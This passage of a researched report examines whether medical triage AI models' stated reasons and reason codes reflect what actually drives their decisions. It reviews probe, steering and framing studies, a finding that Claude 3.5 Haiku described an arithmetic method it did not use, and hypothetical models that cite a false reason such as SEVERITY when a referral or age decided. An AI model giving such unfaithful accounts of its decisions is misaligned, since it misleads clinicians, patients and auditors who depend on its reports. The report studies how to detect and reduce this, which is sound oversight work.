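All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have its weights can also examine its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a feature, such as the severity of an illness, from the activations. Patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another, and steering shifts them in a chosen direction. If the hospital could detect severity in the activations for the woman's record, it could weaken that signal and see whether the decision changed. If ADMIT became DECLINE, and a random change of the same size did not have this effect, the hospital would have good evidence that severity drove the admission.

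Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used probes to study answer format. They gave three models 60 cases and had them choose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. The clinical text was the same whether the model answered with a letter or in free text. The probe scores below measure how well a probe could tell emergencies from other cases, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

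| Model | Correct, letter | Correct, free text | Probe on the case text | Probe just before the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The difference in accuracy for Qwen could be due to chance. For the smaller Gemma, much of the problem came from which letter stood for which option, something a reason code would never mention. Reassigning the letters, without changing any facts about the patients, raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%.

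Probes predicted urgency from the model's activations on the case text equally well in both formats, and less well from activations just before the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format mainly affects how the model turns its representation of the case into an answer. The equal performance on the case text is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The instruction to answer with a letter came after the case, and activations in these models depend only on the text up to that point, so those for the case text could hardly have differed. The researchers acknowledge that the design guarantees some of the similarity.

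A probe can miss information that a model uses. Just before Qwen gave its letter, the probe did no better than guessing, yet Qwen chose an acceptable letter 75% of the time. Information about urgency must have reached the answer in a form that the probe couldn't read, or through later layers. Even when a probe can read a feature, that feature may not influence the answer. When the researchers removed or steered features associated with the format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

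### A gap between what a model encodes and what it does

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a gap of this second kind in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%, where guessing would score 50%, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour.

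The two percentages measure different things, and the gap is probably smaller than 53 points. The software that read the answers searched for certain urgent phrases and missed others. With a better search, the share of hazards flagged rose to 72.9%. The probe's score may also partly reflect writing style. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell those two sources apart would have scored about 83%. The actual score is well above that, so the activations seem to contain information about hazards that the model often fails to act on.

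Basu and colleagues tried to make the model act on it. Strong steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of the 65 correct warnings into misses. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so they don't show how many harmless cases the steering turned into false alarms. Weaker steering did no better than random steering. Changing features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts, changed no answers. Neither did the random control, so the edit may have been too weak.

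In a second model, Steerling-8B, suppressing concepts linked to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 misses and turned 25 of 47 correct warnings into errors. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and turned 29 correct warnings into errors. The 17 corrections therefore do not prove that the hazard concepts drive the decision, since almost any disturbance would have changed some answers.

### What a frame does to the activations

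Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, looked for the effect of framing inside three small models. They rewrote cases to emphasise different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. The table shows how often the decision changed in medical triage, with the rate for a plain paraphrase in brackets.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
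|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 58.0% (26.4%) | 48.0% (28.3%) | 45.0% (34.0%) |
| Time horizon | 78.8% (42.2%) | 56.0% (12.5%) | 55.2% (23.5%) |
| Vividness | 32.2% (32.8%) | 10.8% (7.0%) | 17.0% (17.8%) |

Vividness had little more effect than a paraphrase. The other two frames had large effects, but the researchers had aimed them against the option each model originally preferred, so everyday differences in wording would probably matter less. The frames are also not strictly equivalent, since "months from now" specifies when a consequence will occur.

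To see where the change arose, Hwang and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the words they made most likely. Cases where the decision changed differed from the others mainly in the later layers. The frame about time produced words such as "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral. The frame about values had a large effect on decisions but produced no readable pattern, so an auditor who looked only for recognisable words would have missed that effect.

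The researchers also combined a prompt about core values with steering, and removed the directions in the activations that were most sensitive to time and vividness. With this method, the time frame changed 13.3% of Llama's decisions across all subjects, down from 30.2%. When they left out only the removal, it changed 45.6%. The removed directions therefore seem to have carried some of the frame's influence, although the rest of the method made the model less stable on its own.

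Asking for a rationale before the decision made the decision flip more often. The rationale may have repeated the frame's language, and that may have influenced the decision, but the flip rates can't establish this.

### A correct answer with the wrong method

None of these studies compared the model's activations with a reason the model gave. Researchers at Anthropic made that comparison for arithmetic in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another computed its last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

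Both methods give 95, so no test based on inputs and outputs could have exposed the error. A reason code is less open to this error because a code such as SEVERITY names a feature that mattered, not the steps of the calculation. A rationale that describes how the model weighed one consideration and then another does describe steps, and confirming them would require examining the model's activations.

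Hospitals that use commercial models such as GPT or Claude can't inspect the models' activations, and the triage and framing studies examined much smaller models. Those hospitals can still reverse the order of the fields, and they can supply a different code if the vendor's interface lets them write the beginning of the model's answer. If the interface doesn't allow this, they could state in the prompt that someone has already coded the case as CAPACITY, but that would test how the model responds to another person's opinion.

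## What readers do with stated reasons and how to make them more accurate

A doctor who sees the recommendation ADMIT with the reason code SEVERITY can't rerun the model on the patient's record fifty times before she acts, so she has to judge the recommendation partly by its stated reason. Experiments suggest that readers are not very good at this.

### Radiologists with and without an explanation

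Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine series. One group had no help from a model. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format: a short answer with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (the five most likely diagnoses, each with a brief justification), or a chain of thought that argued step by step for one diagnosis.

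| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice, in points (95% interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis.

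In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses less often when it gave step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) than when it gave a differential diagnosis, but about as often as when it gave a short answer. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Part of the chain of thought's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right in that format and 15 with the short answer. The chain of thought had no significant benefit when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats. They object to dropping the other cases because those are where advice mattered most, and an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the chain of thought.

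Errors in the explanation affected radiologists less than errors in the diagnosis. In the chain-of-thought group, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% when it was wrong. With the other two formats, a wrong explanation lowered the rate by 9 and 13 points. The study rated whether explanations were medically correct, not whether they reflected what drove the model's decision. But if specialists often accept a diagnosis whose explanation contains a medical error, they are unlikely to notice when a medically sound reason had nothing to do with the decision.

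### Readers who cannot check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to eight difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. They chose participants who could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people. The acceptance rates given below for wrong answers are calculated from the study's other figures.

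| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The paper calls one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. This is a little harsh, because they raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Only two-sided explanations made people reject more wrong answers. Each group made only about 200 judgments, so none of the differences in overall accuracy between groups is clearly larger than chance could explain.

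Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some responses contained explanations that the researchers had told the model to falsify. People who rated the responses one at a time trusted those with false explanations as much as the rest. They ranked them lower only when they could compare several responses side by side, which a doctor who sees one reason code at a time can't do.

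These findings fit the wider pattern of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. But the bias may be weaker in real work than in many experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find the bias under those conditions found much less of it.

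### Choosing an adviser for its reasons

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated how much a decision appeals to people from how much its reasons do. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or stay home and prepare for work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's own values for the opposite option.

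Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40%), followed by the one that matched them on both (31%) and the one that matched only their decision (29%). When they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, no adviser was reliably preferred. The share who wanted no adviser was 12% for a consultation and 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

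These were hypothetical choices about personal matters, so they don't measure how far people would follow medical advice. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the "opposite" one. Still, the replies used the same value to justify either option. A patient who values independence might like a decision against admission that mentions it, although a model could have written an equally attractive argument for admission.

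### How a false reason misleads

Suppose, as before, that the model admits the woman with heart failure because the head of cardiology referred her, but returns the reason code SEVERITY. The doctor on duty checks the patient's oxygen, finds it low and agrees. The check is sensible, but it can't show that the referral tipped the decision. If the doctor knew that, she might look again at the two other patients waiting for the bed.

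A patient who is given the wrong reason for a refusal can waste an appeal on it. If a model refuses a 74-year-old woman a bed because of her age but returns SAFETY_RISK and mentions frailty, her family may get a letter from a physiotherapist saying that she walks five miles a day. The new record still gives her age, so the model declines again. With the true reason, the family could have argued that age alone is no ground for refusing her the bed.

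Even a partly true code can mislead an auditor. In the invented table of effects, the model refuses 30 of every 100 patients like her. If every refusal carries the code CAPACITY, an auditor might conclude that extra beds would end the refusals, but the model would still refuse 15 in 100 if nobody else needed the bed. Treating the patients as if they were 44 would cut refusals to 10 in 100, but an auditor who only counted codes would have no reason to look at age.

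### What health rules require

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of care before the patient receives it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the largest US public insurance programs, requires many insurers to explain a refusal. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* (last updated September 21, 2026) lists three options for insurers: approve the request, ask for more information, or deny it with "a specific reason for the denial". Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers’ prior authorization denial rates go public* confirms that the requirement applies from 2026. A proposed CMS rule, CMS-0062-P, would change how insurers report their decisions.

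The rule applies to Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans, among others (CMS, 2024). It does not cover traditional Medicare or prior authorisation for drugs. The American Society of Hematology says it also excludes commercial insurers, but HealthPayerIntelligence reports that it covers plans sold on the federal insurance exchanges.

CMS declined to define "specific reason". According to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* (2024), the agency suggested that a reason could refer to the plan provisions behind the denial or cite the coverage criteria. An insurer's model could cite a real criterion that did not influence its decision. Such a citation is arguably not the reason "for the denial", and the rule's purpose supports this reading, because a doctor can't correct a request or appeal effectively without knowing what was wrong with the request.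 But CMS has not spelled out a standard like the one for credit, where lenders must describe the factors they actually considered. According to Becker's, the statistics that insurers must publish cover approvals, denials, waiting times and appeals, but not reasons.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on which programs are exempt from regulation as medical devices. It dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued on January 6. By law, a program must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision without directing it. It must also be intended to let the clinician "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

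According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that developers meet this last criterion by stating the intended use, the patients covered and the inputs required, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A summary by the law firm Katten in the National Law Review adds relevant facts about the individual patient and anything known to be missing. A doctor could use this information to judge whether the woman needs a monitored bed, but still wouldn't know whether severity or the referral had produced the model's recommendation. FDA therefore recommends giving clinicians a basis they can understand and check, but these recommendations don't include a test of whether that basis drove the output.

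The guidance is not binding, and software that fails the criteria is subject to FDA oversight as a device, not banned. The hospital's bed software might well fail them. Another article in the National Law Review reports that FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The decision here is urgent because the emergency department has to place the woman tonight.

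### Remedies compared

Neither rule requires a hospital to check whether its reason codes match what drove the decisions, but a hospital could choose to make them more accurate. There are several ways to do this, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Remedy | Status | Evidence about faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Better examples and prompts | Tested on medical exam questions | No reliable improvement |
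| Instruction tuning | Tested on medical exam questions | Higher scores, but within the margin of error |
| Training the decision and rationale together | Tested on nurses' triage notes | None, because the tests measured agreement |
| Training on altered questions | Tested outside medicine | Large gain for planted cues, small gain otherwise |
| Computing the code from measured effects | Proposed; researchers have tested only the measurement | Faithful by design, apart from errors of measurement |
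| Several codes and "none of these" | Proposed | None |
| Two wordings, with changed codes flagged | Proposed | None |

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the faithfulness score of Matton and colleagues, where 1 is perfect, to test GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on MedQA from 0.17 to 0.21 but lowered the larger Llama's from 0.22 to 0.15. Asking for the explanation after the answer gave GPT-4.1-mini its lowest score (0.06) but the smaller Llama its highest (0.42).

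The researchers interpret such differences as evidence that prompts strongly affect faithfulness. But they used only 20 MedQA questions, and the 90% intervals extend about 0.3 on either side of most scores, so the contradictory results could easily be noise. Their claim that more accurate models are less faithful is based on the same 20 questions.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, looked more promising. The tuned versions of Llama scored 0.22 and 0.29, against 0.08 and 0.02 for the untuned ones. The intervals for these scores also overlap, and McMillan and colleagues suspect that the untuned models' rambling explanations made the scoring model less accurate. A hospital would gain little from this result because commercial chat models already have this training.

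**Training the decision and rationale together.** *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on about 171,000 notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, where nurses' advice ranges from home care to going to the emergency department immediately. Each model first learned to write rationales, then to predict the nurse's advice and justify it. In this second stage, the model based its rationales on the correct advice at first and later mostly on its own predictions, since those are what it would have to explain in use.

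This made the rationales agree better with the predicted advice. A second model rated how well each rationale justified the advice, and the largest version scored 4.43 out of 5, compared with 4.13 and 4.19 for an earlier method. The largest version also predicted the nurses' advice slightly better.

Agreement does not show that the rationales are faithful. The model writes its rationale after the prediction, and for the full dataset it learned from rationales that another language model had written to justify the nurses' advice. Those training rationales could not describe what drives the trained model's predictions. Hasan and colleagues did not change facts in the notes to test whether the rationales tracked the predictions, and no person rated the rationales.

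Better agreement between a model's rationale and its advice could even remove a useful warning. In one of the paper's examples, the earlier method wrote that a gasping infant needed immediate evaluation, but advised seeing a doctor within 24 hours. A nurse would notice that contradiction, but would be less likely to catch the error if the model had learned to write a plausible justification for waiting. The new method got both the rationale and the advice right in this example.

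In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model directly for the accuracy that counterfactual tests measure. They ran the model on a question with and without an added cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A second model read the chain of thought from the version with the cue and tried to predict the answer the first model gave without it. If the prediction failed, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state whether the cue had swayed it. The researchers then trained the first model on the rewrites that made the prediction succeed.

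The score, from 0 to 100, combines how often a reader model detected a cue's influence with how often it correctly ruled one out. Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. Telling the model how it would be tested, or having it reason for longer, helped less. With more general changes to the questions, predictions became only about 2 points more accurate, and the benefit did not extend to cues that counted against an answer. A hospital would therefore have to train on influences that count against admission as well as those that favor it.

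The trained model may still defer to professors, but its chain of thought is more likely to mention it. That would be useful for the woman's referral, because the hospital could then decide whether seniority should count. But the experiments covered logic, ethics, law and general knowledge, and they improved chains of thought, not reason codes. A hospital also can't train a commercial model this way unless the vendor allows it.

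A hospital could compute the reason code instead of asking the model for one. After each decision, its software would edit one feature of the record at a time, rerun the model and report the feature with the largest effect in favour of the decision. Lenders compute codes from scorecards in much the same way. Matton and colleagues built their measurements to assess explanations, so using them to produce codes would be a new application.

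Testing the woman's five features would take 300 runs, 50 on the original record and 50 on each of the five edited records. With the invented effects of 0.30 for severity and 0.10 for expected benefit, severity would rank above expected benefit in about 98% of such tests. The computed code would have the same limits as any test that edits one feature at a time. For example, it would miss a feature that affected the decision if nobody had thought to edit it.

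Allowing more than one code, and adding codes for age and "none of these", would let the model report drivers that the present format excludes. This change is easy to make, but it doesn't ensure that the model will use the new codes. In the study by Linzmayer and Elhadad, the models were free to mention the planted assertion in their visible answers and usually didn't. The hospital should also limit the number of codes and ask for them in order of importance. Otherwise, a model could always include the driver by listing every code.

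The software could submit each record in both the survival and the mortality wording and flag the patient if the reason codes differ. One run of each wording would produce too many false alarms, because the codes often differ between two runs of the same wording. With the invented code shares used earlier, comparing the most common code from 50 runs of each wording would flag about 97% of patients, while the most common codes from two 50-run batches of the mortality wording would differ only about 5% of the time.

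A flag does not show which code is right, or whether the wording also changed the decision rule. The hospital could give both probabilities in the records it uses for patients, and run the two wordings on a sample of old records to measure how much the codes change with the wording.
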